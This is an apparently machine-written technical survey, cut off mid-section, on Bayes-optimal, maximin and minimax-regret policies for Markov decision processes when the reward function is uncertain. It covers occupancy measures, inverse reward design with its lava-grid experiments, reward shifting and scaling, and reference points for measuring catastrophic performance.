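# Acting safely under an unknown reward function: Bayes-optimal and worst-case policies and how to compute them

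## The problem of choosing a policy when the reward function is unknown

In reinforcement learning, and in the older theory of planning under uncertainty, a designer tells a machine, or agent, what to do by giving it a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world and each action. The agent then looks for the way of behaving that earns the largest total over time. Most of the theory takes the reward function as given, but in practice designers are often unsure which function expresses what they want.

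Suppose a designer can list several reward functions, any of which might be the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions* (Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a vehicle. The physics of the road is the same for every user, but users rank speed, safety and comfort differently, so no single way of driving is best for all of them. The designer could choose the policy with the best average reward over the possible reward functions, or the policy that does best under the worst of them. These policies can behave quite differently. Statisticians have argued about this choice since the mid-twentieth century.

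### Decision processes and occupancy measures

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a, and the world moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The first state is drawn from a starting distribution p₀, and the agent receives a reward R(s, a) at each step. A policy π gives the action to take in each situation, or the probability of each action.

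Later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead carries the weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the total finite in a process that never ends, as Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains, and it favours reaching a goal sooner: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after fifteen steps and 0.84 after seventeen. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops at the next step. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total:

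V(π, R) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

A short rearrangement, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out in full, makes this expression much easier to handle. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so one can gather all the terms that belong to the same state-action pair:

V(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a), with μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

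The sum on the left runs over all state-action pairs. The policy's occupancy measure μ gives how often the policy visits each pair, with later visits discounted. Its entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Dividing μ by this total turns it into a probability distribution and turns the value into an average reward.

Value is therefore linear in the reward function, so a policy's value under the sum of two reward functions is the sum of its values under each. Value is also linear in μ, but it is not linear in the policy itself, because over several steps the action probabilities in different states are multiplied together.

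Not every set of numbers is a possible occupancy measure. The discounted time spent in a state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow from elsewhere:

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a), for every state s′

These equations, together with the requirement that no entry be negative, describe a polytope, a flat-sided region in many dimensions. Every point μ in it corresponds to a policy that takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) / Σ μ(s, b), where the sum runs over all actions b. The corners correspond to deterministic policies. When the reward function is known, the agent maximises a linear function over this region. Some corner always attains the maximum, so the agent does not need to randomise.

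The flow equations do not contain the reward function, so one can compute a policy's occupancy measure once and then score the policy under any number of reward functions, each time with a weighted sum.

### Three criteria for one choice

Let C be the candidate set, the set of reward functions that the agent treats as possibly the true one. The transition probabilities are known and fixed. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) gives a practical reason for treating rewards and transitions differently. One can learn how a system behaves by watching it, and its behaviour is often fairly stable, but rewards vary with the preferences of particular users and can almost never be observed directly.

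If one policy does at least as well as another under every candidate reward function and better under at least one, it dominates the other, and nobody has a reason to pick the dominated policy. Choosing among the remaining policies is harder. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) sets out three prominent criteria for this choice. In MDP notation, they are as follows.

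The Bayes-optimal policy needs a prior, a probability p(R) for each candidate, and has the highest expected value under it:

maximise over π: Σ p(R) V(π, R), summed over R in C

The maximin policy needs no prior. Its value under its own worst candidate is as high as possible:

maximise over π: min { V(π, R) : R in C }

The minimax-regret policy also does without a prior, but it measures a policy against what was achievable. Write B(R) for the value of the best policy for R. The regret of π under R is B(R) − V(π, R), and the criterion makes the largest regret as small as possible:

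minimise over π: max { B(R) − V(π, R) : R in C }

Manski remarks that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret. The two agree when B(R) is the same for every candidate, since regret is then a constant minus value. Otherwise they can choose very different policies. A candidate under which every policy does badly may alone determine the maximin choice, but regret under it is small if no policy could have done much better.

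All three formulas assume that the agent never sees the rewards it earns. If it did, it might learn which candidate reward function is true and change its behavior.

### Acting or waiting

The criteria can favor different choices even when the agent makes only one decision. Suppose a machine can either act, by tidying its owner's desk, or wait. Acting gives a reward of +10 under candidate R1, in which the owner would be very pleased, and −1 under candidate R2, in which the owner would be mildly annoyed. Waiting gives a reward of 0 under both.

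A policy here is the probability x of acting. The occupancy measure assigns x to acting and 1 − x to waiting, so the policy's value is 10x under R1 and −x under R2.

If p is the prior probability of R1, the expected value of acting is 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, which is positive when p exceeds 1/11. An agent that maximizes expected value therefore acts when it gives R1 a probability of 10%, even though it thinks acting is probably a mistake.

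Under maximin, the agent maximizes the smaller of 10x and −x, which is always −x. This is largest at x = 0, so the agent waits. It would still wait if the reward under R1 were ten million instead of ten.

The best achievable value is 10 under R1 and 0 under R2, so an agent that acts with probability x has regret 10(1 − x) under R1 and x under R2. The first regret falls as x rises and the second grows, so the minimax-regret policy sets them equal, at x = 10/11. Its largest regret is then also 10/11.

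| Policy | Value under R1 | Value under R2 | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Always act | 10 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Act with probability 10/11 | 100/11 | −10/11 | −10/11 | 10/11 |

The randomisation may look odd, and some researchers exclude it. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers only deterministic policies, mainly to keep the computation manageable. Under that restriction the agent in the example always acts, and its largest regret rises from 10/11 to 1. Manski offers a more natural reading of the probability, as a share of a population. A health planner who must choose between two treatments of uncertain merit can give one to part of the population and the other to the rest. Diversifying in this way guarantees some error but limits its size. With the payoffs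 above, the formula for the minimax-regret split gives 10/11.

Maximin can also require randomisation, though it does not here. Grand-Clément gives a case with two actions, where only the first gives a reward under one candidate reward function and only the second does under the other. Taking either action with certainty may yield nothing, while choosing between them with a fair coin yields half the maximum reward in expectation under both candidates.

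If acting yields a gain g under R1 and a loss l under R2, the Bayes-optimal agent acts when p exceeds l/(g + l), and the minimax-regret agent acts with probability g/(g + l). With the gain fixed at 10, raising the loss from 1 to 1,000 raises the prior needed for acting from 9 per cent to 99 per cent and lowers the minimax-regret probability of acting to about 1 per cent. Both policies depend on the size of the stakes, but the maximin policy in this example does not.

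### What "safe" can mean

In this setting, a policy can be safe in the sense that we can bound how badly it does under every candidate reward function. The maximin policy guarantees a minimum value, and the minimax-regret policy limits how far its value can fall below the best achievable. Regan and Boutilier point out that if the minimax-regret policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ in expected value, whichever candidate is true. The Bayes-optimal policy has no such guarantee built in. With a possible loss of 1,000 and a prior of 99.5 per cent on R1, the Bayes-optimal agent acts, and loses the full 1,000 if R2 is true.

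Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that worst-case analysis might provide the concrete definitions that work on AI safety often lacks. In their example, some of an agent's candidate reward functions reward a side effect and others penalise it. If the agent guards against the worst candidate, it will try to finish its task without causing the side effect.

These guarantees cover only the listed candidates. Decision theory starts from a list of what Manski calls "known unknowns" and does not address possibilities that nobody thought to list. The guarantees also concern only expected value. An agent that acts with probability 10/11 still waits one time in eleven, and if R1 is true, it then forgoes the whole 10. A policy with low regret can still be disastrous, because when every available policy is terrible under a given candidate, the least terrible one has no regret under that candidate. The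 maximin floor is easy to obtain whenever the agent can do nothing without penalty, but an agent that always does nothing is of little use to its owner.

### From Wald to the unknown reward setting

The statistician Abraham Wald posed the general problem in work that began in 1939 and culminated in his book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). A statistician must choose a rule for turning data into decisions. The rule's expected loss, which Wald called risk, depends on a probability distribution that the statistician does not know. Robbins (1951), in *Book Reviews*, describes Wald's two answers. The statistician minimises the average risk if a prior is known, and otherwise treats Nature as the opponent in a zero-sum game and minimises the largest risk.

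Robbins saw the two answers as extremes of optimism and pessimism, expected most statisticians to fall somewhere in between, and doubted that the worst-case answer would be very useful. For example, the minimax estimate of a coin's bias from many tosses has a lower risk than the observed proportion only if the true bias is close to one half, and the advantage there is slight. Robbins was more interested in Wald's main theorem: under very general conditions, for any decision rule there is a Bayes solution whose risk is no higher under any of the possible distributions. Averaging and worst-case protection are therefore less opposed than they seem, and later theory connects them through the least favourable prior, under which the Bayes-optimal policy has its highest risk.

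Leonard Savage, another founder of decision theory, called Wald's criterion "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 and complained that in some cases no amount of evidence would change the decision of anyone who followed it. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, finds the same fault in the choice between medical treatments, where a maximin planner ignores the results of a clinical trial whatever they are. In common trial designs, a minimax-regret planner does nearly the same as one who picks the treatment with the better average result. Savage was the first to suggest minimax regret, though he did not endorse it.

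In 1954 Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret because an option that nobody would choose can change which of the other options it selects. Suppose we add a third action to the act-or-wait example that pays +10 under R2 and −1,000 under R1. The best value under R2 is now 10 instead of 0, so an agent that acts with probability x and otherwise waits has a regret of 10 + x there, and its largest regret is smallest at x = 0. Giving the new action some probability only increases the largest regret. Adding an action that the agent never takes therefore switches it from nearly always acting to always waiting. Chernoff considered this a serious defect. Manski replies that what counts is the effect on welfare, and that a minimax-regret choice, when it is unique, is never dominated. The reply is fair, but the choice still depends on which policies the designer counts as available.

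Research on robust MDPs, which grew from the mid-2000s, mostly concerned uncertain transition probabilities and mostly used maximin. Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, traces the use of minimax regret for imprecise rewards to papers from 2009 and 2010 by Xu and Mannor and by Regan and Boutilier. Regan and Boutilier's paper on reward elicitation, first published in 2009, represents the agent's knowledge as a set of feasible reward functions with no prior over it. They used the minimax-regret solution to decide which question to ask the user next, such as whether the reward for a given state and action is at least some number b. In 2019, Eysenbach and colleagues gave the name "unknown reward setting" to a family of MDPs that differ only in their reward functions. They placed a prior over the family and trained neural networks to approximate both the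 Bayes-optimal policy and the policy with the best worst case.

The term "minimax" refers to different policies in different papers. Wald worked with losses, so protecting against the worst case meant minimising the maximum loss. With rewards, the same idea becomes maximising the minimum reward. Eysenbach and colleagues still use "minimax policy" for the maximin policy defined above, whereas Regan and Boutilier use "minimax optimal" for the policy that minimises the largest regret. In the act-or-wait example, an agent following the maximin policy never acts, and one minimising the largest regret acts ten times out of eleven.

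## Where the candidate reward functions come from and how they are put on one scale

The act-or-wait example started with two candidate reward functions, R1 and R2, and each action's payoff under both. In practice, someone has to obtain the candidates by asking an expert, watching people act, or collecting their judgements about which of two results is better. These methods often don't determine how payoffs under one candidate compare with payoffs under another, and some of the policies depend heavily on that comparison.

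### Bounds, demonstrations and comparisons

An expert who cannot give the exact reward for a state and action may still be willing to say that it lies between −5 and −1. Each such statement rules out some possible reward functions, as does each answer to the questions that Regan and Boutilier put to users. The remaining functions form a candidate set without probabilities. By stating numbers, the expert also chooses a zero and a unit, which all the candidates share.

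Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. Since nobody acts perfectly, the agent needs a model of how people choose. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses several such models. In one of them, the Boltzmann-rational model, a demonstrator in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β A(s, a)), where A(s, a) is minus the value lost by taking a instead of the best action. A larger β means the demonstrator picks the better actions more reliably. To get a posterior, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability of the observed actions under it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

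Suppose that R1 and R2 are initially equally likely, that β is 1, and that the agent sees its owner tidy the desk. An owner with R1 would do this with probability 0.99995, and an owner with R2 with probability 0.27, so the posterior probability of R1 rises from 50 to 79 per cent. If the owner leaves the desk alone, the probability of R1 falls to 0.006 per cent, because an owner who would gain 10 points by tidying would almost never leave it untidied.

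*Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) describes a method that does this kind of inference for visual tasks in minutes, where earlier methods would have taken days. It compresses the agent's observations into a small set of learned features, then uses a few human judgements about which of two trajectories, or courses of action, is better.

Such judgements can also be the only data. If two trajectories have total rewards G₁ and G₂, the usual model says that a person prefers the second with probability

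exp(β G₂) / (exp(β G₁) + exp(β G₂))

Language model developers fit reward models in much the same way, using people's choices between pairs of answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats a reward function inferred from a choice model as a proxy for a true one that is too complex to write down. Training several reward models on the same comparisons produces a set of candidate reward functions, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical justification for using such ensembles.

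### A written reward function as evidence

Even a reward function that the designer wrote by hand can serve as evidence about a different, true one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer writes a reward function with these three terrains in mind, but the robot later meets lava, which the engineer never thought about. If the robot treats the written reward function as the true one, it may drive through the lava.

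But a reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour in the environment the engineer had in mind, because that environment had no lava. The engineer's choice of one function over the other is therefore no evidence about whether lava should be penalised.

Inverse reward design, or IRD, turns this argument into a calculation. The reward for a trajectory ξ is w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists features such as the number of grass cells crossed and w gives a weight to each. Let v be the weights that the designer wrote down and M the training environment. The designer expects a robot with weights v to follow each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(v·φ(ξ)), so that better trajectories are more likely. Let f(v) be the average feature counts of that robot in M. If the true weights are w, its behaviour is worth w·f(v), and IRD assumes that designers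 tend to write weights that lead to valuable behaviour in training:

P(v | w, M) = exp(β w·f(v)) / Z(w)

The number β now measures how good the designer is at this job. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·f(v)) / Z(w)

The written weights affect the posterior only through the behaviour f(v). In a training environment without lava, the lava entry of f is zero whatever weights the designer writes, so the weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot is exactly as uncertain about the lava weight after seeing the reward function as it was before.

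The hard part is the normalising constant,

Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·f(v′)) dv′

which runs over every set of weights v′ that the designer could have written. It measures how well the alternatives would have done if w were true. Without it, a candidate that gives a high reward to every trajectory would look more probable than the others merely for being generous. Finding f(v′) for a single v′ means solving a planning problem, and the whole integral changes with w, so the robot cannot compute it once and forget about it.

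Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the integral with a finite sample of weights. The robot solves the planning problem for each and stores the resulting feature counts fᵢ. In the notation used here, the formula in Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, is

Z(w) ≈ exp(β w·f(w)) + Σ exp(β w·fᵢ)

The stored counts can be reused for every candidate, so a new w requires solving only one more planning problem, to compute f(w). Including that extra term helped in practice. Hadfield-Menell's explanation is that the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and planning with w yields the behaviour that scores highest under w.

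The other approximation integrates over trajectories instead of weights:

Z(w) ≈ [ ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ ]^β

With this constant, IRD becomes a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes how it would have behaved in training under the written reward function, then treats that behaviour as if it had been demonstrated β times. β is larger when the designer is assumed to be more competent.

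Later papers extended the method to more than one training environment. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each environment, and the robot combines them into one posterior by treating them as independent given the true reward. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), an assistant proposes new environments to the designer, choosing them to lower regret after deployment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops the requirement that the true reward be linear in known features and requires only that Bayesian inference over the space of reward functions be feasible.

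### The lava experiments

A robot that maximises expected reward under the IRD posterior behaves as if the average weights were certain. To make it avoid terrain with an uncertain reward, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and planned for the worst of them. They considered two versions:

maximise over ξ: minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

maximise over ξ: Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

The upper formula applies the maximin criterion to the sampled candidates. In the lower one, the worst weights can change from step to step, so the robot gives each state the lowest reward that any sample assigns to it. This is more cautious and was substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison, probably because the number of samples was small. Planning over whole trajectories, as in the upper formula, works only if a single sample contains a bad value for every dangerous terrain, whereas the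 stepwise version can take the bad values from different samples.

The main experiments took place in "Lavaland", a grid on which the robot moves in four directions. Training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. Test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The researchers compared a robot that took the written reward literally with robots that used one of the two IRD approximations, and measured the fraction of runs in which each robot entered lava.

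In two simple versions, the robot could read the terrain directly and the researchers drew the written reward at random. One version tested side effects by giving the robot an indicator for lava that never came on in training. The other tested reward hacking with two sensors that always agreed in training. At test time, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. Since the training data could not show which sensor mattered, a cautious robot should head for cells that both sensors read as the target.

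Two harder versions had no terrain indicators. Instead, each terrain type produced random observations of 50 numbers, with its own mean and spread. The designer had in mind rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but had forgotten lava. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 observations of the three known terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to identify the terrain and assigned the rewards to its outputs.

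The IRD robots entered lava less often than the literal robot in both simple versions, and the results with raw observations were much the same. All methods did much worse with the classifier. It had to label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target, so there was a good chance that it would label at least one lava cell on the map as the target. The paper gives the fractions only in a bar chart, whose axis runs to 0.4 for the simple versions and 0.8 for the harder ones.

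These experiments show that the inference can detect what the training environment left undetermined about the reward, even when no feature directly represents the danger. They are weaker evidence that the resulting robot is useful, because they measured only contact with lava, and a robot that never left its starting cell would have scored perfectly. The researchers had also chosen the planner's settings by comparing them on the two simple tasks, and the main experiment compared the IRD robot only with the literal robot. They acknowledge that the IRD robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, and that IRD needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward.

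### Shifting and scaling a candidate

Adding a constant to one reward function can also change the worst-case planner's policy, even though it leaves the preferences that function represents unchanged. In the act-or-wait example, adding 5 to every payoff of R2 raises the payoff for acting from −1 to 4 and the payoff for waiting from 0 to 5. Acting still yields 1 point less than waiting, so the owner's preferences under R2 are the same as before. An agent that acts with probability x now has a value of 10x under R1 and 5 − x under R2. The smaller of these is largest where they are equal, at x = 5/11, so the maximin agent, which used to wait, now acts almost half the time.

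The change does not affect which policy is best under the other two criteria. The extra 5 points raise every policy's expected value by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Under R2, each policy's value and the best achievable value both rise by 5, so regret does not change.

Multiplying the payoffs of R1 by 100 also leaves the owner's preferences under R1 unchanged, but it affects different policies. The agent that maximises expected value now acts when 1000p exceeds 1 − p, so its threshold falls from 1/11 to 1/1001. The minimax-regret agent acts with probability 1000/1001 instead of 10/11. The maximin agent still waits, but only because waiting pays zero under both candidates. If we had first added 5 to every payoff in R2, the multiplication would have cut the maximin agent's probability of acting from 5/11 to 5/1001.

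| Payoffs | Prior on R1 above which the Bayes-optimal agent acts | Maximin probability of acting | Minimax-regret probability of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | 1/11 | 0 | 10/11 |
| 5 added to R2 | 1/11 | 5/11 | 10/11 |
| R1 multiplied by 100 | 1/1001 | 0 | 1000/1001 |
| Each candidate rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last row shows a popular way to make candidates comparable, which is to give the worst policy under each candidate a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. This removes both arbitrary constants, but also the information that the owner cares ten times as much about a tidy desk under R1 as about an untouched one under R2. If the owner's preferences really do differ by that ratio, the rescaled agent is far too reluctant to act.

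Adding the same constant to every candidate, or multiplying every candidate by the same positive constant, changes none of the policies. The policies can change only when the constants differ between candidates.

### What the data leave open

Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited data of different kinds can reveal about a reward function. Demonstrations cannot reveal potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole trajectory, the amount added for arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The value of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, as it did when R2 gained 5 points.

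A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator behaves identically before and after such a change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by moving reward among the possible next states without altering the average. Demonstrations therefore do not determine the constant that the maximin policy depends on.

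You can infer the scale of the reward function from demonstrations only if you already know β. The choice probabilities depend on β multiplied by the value lost, so a careless person (low β) with strong preferences can look the same as a careful person (high β) with weak ones. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, the choices give even less information about scale, because someone who tidies the desk every time might gain 10 points from it or a tenth of a point.

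How much comparisons determine about the reward function depends on what people compare. If they compare whole trajectories from the start, a constant added to both values cancels, so the comparisons can't determine it. If they compare fragments of any length, including an empty one, their choices also show whether a single step is better than nothing, which fixes the zero. Comparing clips of equal length does not fix the zero, because a constant added to every step's reward raises both totals equally. Language-model comparisons have a similar ambiguity. People compare two answers to the same prompt, so the scores can all shift by any amount that depends only on the prompt without changing the predicted choices.

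Mistakes in comparing trajectories help to find the scale of a person's reward function. A person who never errs reveals only which trajectory is better. In the Boltzmann model, a person errs more often when the difference in reward is small, so the error rate shows how large the difference is. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends on the exact form of the noise, and real people are rarely Boltzmann-rational.

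Skalse and colleagues show that most of this ambiguity is harmless for someone who wants a single reward function to optimise in the environment where the data came from, because all the reward functions that fit the data usually have the same optimal policies. Noiseless comparisons are an exception when outcomes are random. The ambiguity does matter for an agent that keeps several candidates, because it has to weigh a point of reward under one against a point under another. Someone must then choose the constants that put the candidates on one scale, whether deliberately or by default.

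Even a single learned reward function can become unreliable when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards depend on the next state, the data may not at all constrain the expected reward of an action whose effects have changed.

### Reference points

Hadfield-Menell argues for choosing the zero deliberately. Suppose there are two actions, and the features are shifted so that the second has a reward of zero under every candidate. A maximin agent restricted to picking one action then chooses the second unless the first is better under every candidate. This is why the agent waits in the act-or-wait example. If acting is assigned zero instead, waiting has a reward of −10 under R1 and +1 under R2, and the maximin agent always acts.

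Perfect inference would not always remove the problem, contrary to Hadfield-Menell's suggestion that the arbitrary shifts in the posterior would then cancel. The act-or-wait agent knows both candidates exactly, yet its action still depends on the choice of zero.

The remedy is to subtract a reference value c(R) from each candidate before taking the minimum:

maximise over π: min { V(π, R) − c(R) : R in C }

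If c(R) is the value of some fixed behaviour under R, any constant added to R changes both terms equally and cancels. Setting c(R) to B(R), the best achievable value, turns the formula into minimax regret. Setting it to the value of a reference policy gives the policy with the best guaranteed improvement over that reference. These subtractions don't put the reward functions in a common unit, so multiplying R1 by 100 can still change the result.

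The choice of reference policy can completely determine the maximin policy. Suppose the reference policy in the act-or-wait example acts with probability y. Acting with probability x then improves on it by 10(x − y) under R1 and by y − x under R2. One of these is negative unless x = y, so the maximin agent copies the reference policy for any y.

For the lava robot, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. If the initial state is set to zero reward under every candidate, the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly. If the average feature counts from training are set to zero reward instead, the robot tries to reproduce the behaviour that the written reward led to in training. The third reference point is c(R) = log ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ, which adjusts for how much reward is available under each candidate. When one trajectory is much better than the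 rest, this logarithm is close to the largest exponent, so using it is close to using B(R) and therefore to minimax regret.

The training behaviour worked best in their preliminary comparison. They attribute this to the similarity between training and test maps, where the robot could usually find a route much like one it would have taken in training, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation. Whether a human demonstrator's behaviour is a good reference also depends on the situation. An agent that falls back on copying a competent person is more useful than one that stands still, but it needs data on that person, and a guarantee of doing no worse than the demonstrator is little help if the demonstrator was bad at the task.

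Another option is to compare the outcome of a policy with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. This differs from a comparison with the initial state because the world keeps changing. If a robot arrives at a burning house, every policy looks bad compared with the house as the robot found it, but a policy that saves half the furniture looks good compared with how the house would have ended up without the robot. This comparison requires predicting how the world, including the people in it, would change without the agent.

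### Baseline and orthogonal value

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) builds on the no-agent comparison. It criticizes measuring an agent by its distance from the optimum, as regret does. Suppose the best possible value is 10 and an agent achieves 5. The agent did a lot of good if the world without it would have been worth 2, but it did harm if that world would have been worth 8. Regret is 5 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a harmful agent from a merely suboptimal one. The minimax-regret policy's guarantee therefore doesn't show whether leaving the agent switched off would have been better.

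They call the value without the agent the baseline value, V₀. A value below V₀ means the agent did harm, but not necessarily a catastrophe, since the harm could be a knocked-over vase. To measure how bad the harm is, they need a second point on the scale. They think the worst achievable value is a poor choice because only a malicious agent would aim for it, whereas the usual worry is an agent that wrecks things as a by-product of pursuing something else.

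Instead they use the orthogonal value, V⊥. This is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it is a random sequence of states that is independent of the true reward function and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ (1 − η) V₀ + η V⊥

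When V₀ is larger than V⊥, η is the fraction of V₀ − V⊥ that the agent has destroyed. At η = 1, the world is only as good as an arbitrary one.

Marklund and colleagues consider a 48-by-48 grid with one randomly placed spot to seek and another to avoid. Human activity has already brought the state close to the good spot and continues to move it closer. With γ = 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting point and 3.7 from further improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, because a state chosen without regard to the two spots is equally likely to be near either. Performance is thus 0.5-catastrophic at about 3.9 or less. An agent that achieves 8 improves slightly on the baseline, even if a perfect agent would achieve more.

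They use the video game Minecraft, in which players build cities out of blocks, to argue that a fall to the orthogonal value would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. A 12-symbol program can describe a world in which each of a billion positions holds a random block of one of 440 types. Such a world would almost certainly contain no city, not even the one the designer hates most, so it is still far better than the worst case. They argue that no program this short could describe a desirable city, since it would have to specify some of the things that make a city desirable. The argument is informal and depends on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which a single symbol names the ideal city. They regard such languages as pathological.

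They also considered random actions as a reference point. In Minecraft, an agent that presses buttons at random hardly affects the world, so its value is only slightly below the baseline. In other environments, random actions could do great damage, so the same reference point would mean something quite different.

The two reference values give the scale a zero and a unit, so shifting all the reward functions by the same amount or multiplying them all by the same factor leaves η unchanged. However, V, V₀ and V⊥ are averages over the designer's uncertainty about the true reward function, so multiplying only one candidate by 100 gives it more influence on all three and can change η. An agent can also beat the baseline on average and still be disastrous under one candidate.

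## Maximising average reward when nothing more can be learned

Once a designer has put the candidate reward functions on one scale and given each a probability, finding the Bayes-optimal policy is no harder than finding the best policy for a single known reward function. This holds as long as the agent gets no further evidence about which candidate is true. The drawback is that the resulting agent acts as if it were certain of the reward function.

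### Averaging the candidates

The Bayes-optimal policy maximises the sum of p(R) V(π, R) over the candidates R in C. In terms of the occupancy measure μ, this sum is

Σ p(R) V(π, R) = Σ p(R) [ Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a) ]

where the inner sum runs over state-action pairs. The number μ(s, a) is the same under every candidate, so we can add up the candidates first:

Σ p(R) V(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) R̄(s, a) = V(π, R̄), with R̄(s, a) = Σ p(R) R(s, a)

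Every policy's expected value under the prior equals its value under the mean reward function R̄, so the best policy for R̄ is Bayes-optimal. We can search for it with any standard planning or reinforcement learning method, and the agent never needs to randomise. In the act-or-wait example, the mean reward for acting is 11p − 1, as found earlier.

Averaging the rewards is different from planning for the most probable candidate. If R1 has a probability of 40 per cent, acting has an expected value of 3.4, but an agent that plans for R2 waits and gets nothing. Averaging also differs from planning for each candidate separately and then picking a plan at random according to the candidates' probabilities. An agent that did this would act 40 per cent of the time, for an expected value of 1.36.

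The derivation holds only if μ is the same under every candidate. This fails if the agent can learn, because it could then go to different places depending on which candidate was true. It also fails if the transition probabilities are uncertain. Suppose a door either always opens or never opens, with equal probability. The chance that it opens twice in a row is 1/2, but a model with averaged transitions gives 1/4 because it treats each attempt as an independent 50 per cent chance. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (Dimitrakakis, 2011) notes that the best policy for such an averaged model can be much worse than the best available policy. In a comparison with eight possible models, it fell well short when the agent was very uncertain, and the gap closed when most of the probability lay on one model.

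The policy that maximises expected value also minimises expected regret, because regret is B(R) − V(π, R) and the expectation of B(R) does not depend on the policy. Ramachandran and Amir proved a version of this in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) for an agent that learns from an expert's behaviour. They claimed that it holds however one combines the losses from different starting states, but their proof covers only sums, and the claim can fail if one takes the largest loss instead. Suppose R1 and R2 are equally likely. Policy A loses 1 point from one starting state under R1 and 1 point from another under R2, so its largest loss is always 1. Policy B loses nothing under R1, but loses 1.1 points from one of these states and 1 from the other under R2. Policy B has a higher expected total loss than policy A (1.05 instead of 1), but its expected largest loss is only 0.55.

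Replacing the candidates with R̄ also hides how much regret remains. At p = 1/2, acting is the best choice under R̄, so its regret against R̄ is zero. Its expected regret against the true reward function is 0.5, because half the time the agent should have waited. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* makes the general point that replacing a reward the agent cannot observe with its expectation preserves expected utility but not Bayesian regret.

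If there are too many candidate reward functions to list, the agent can estimate R̄ from samples. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm takes a random walk through a grid of reward functions and visits the more probable ones more often. To calculate how probable a reward function is, the algorithm needs the best policy for it, which can take a lot of computation to find. It therefore keeps the current policy and revises it only when it is no longer optimal. Each revision usually takes a few steps of computation. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, policies learned this way lost substantially less value than those from an earlier method that inferred a single reward function.

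### Training on the average or on one candidate at a time

Eysenbach and colleagues used the derivation to train neural networks. Their algorithm runs the current policy, scores each step with the mean reward, adjusts the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeats until the policy settles. They compared it with drawing one candidate at random for each episode (one complete run of the task). This baseline adapts domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the details of a simulator so that a robot does not rely on them.

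In their test, the agent starts at the point (−4, −4) on a plane and has to reach (4, 4), with nine zones in between. At each step, it earns a reward equal to how much closer it has moved to the goal. Under the i-th candidate, it also loses 10 for each step that ends in zone i. The nine candidates are equally likely, so under the mean reward function the agent loses 10/9, about 1.11, for each step that ends in any zone.

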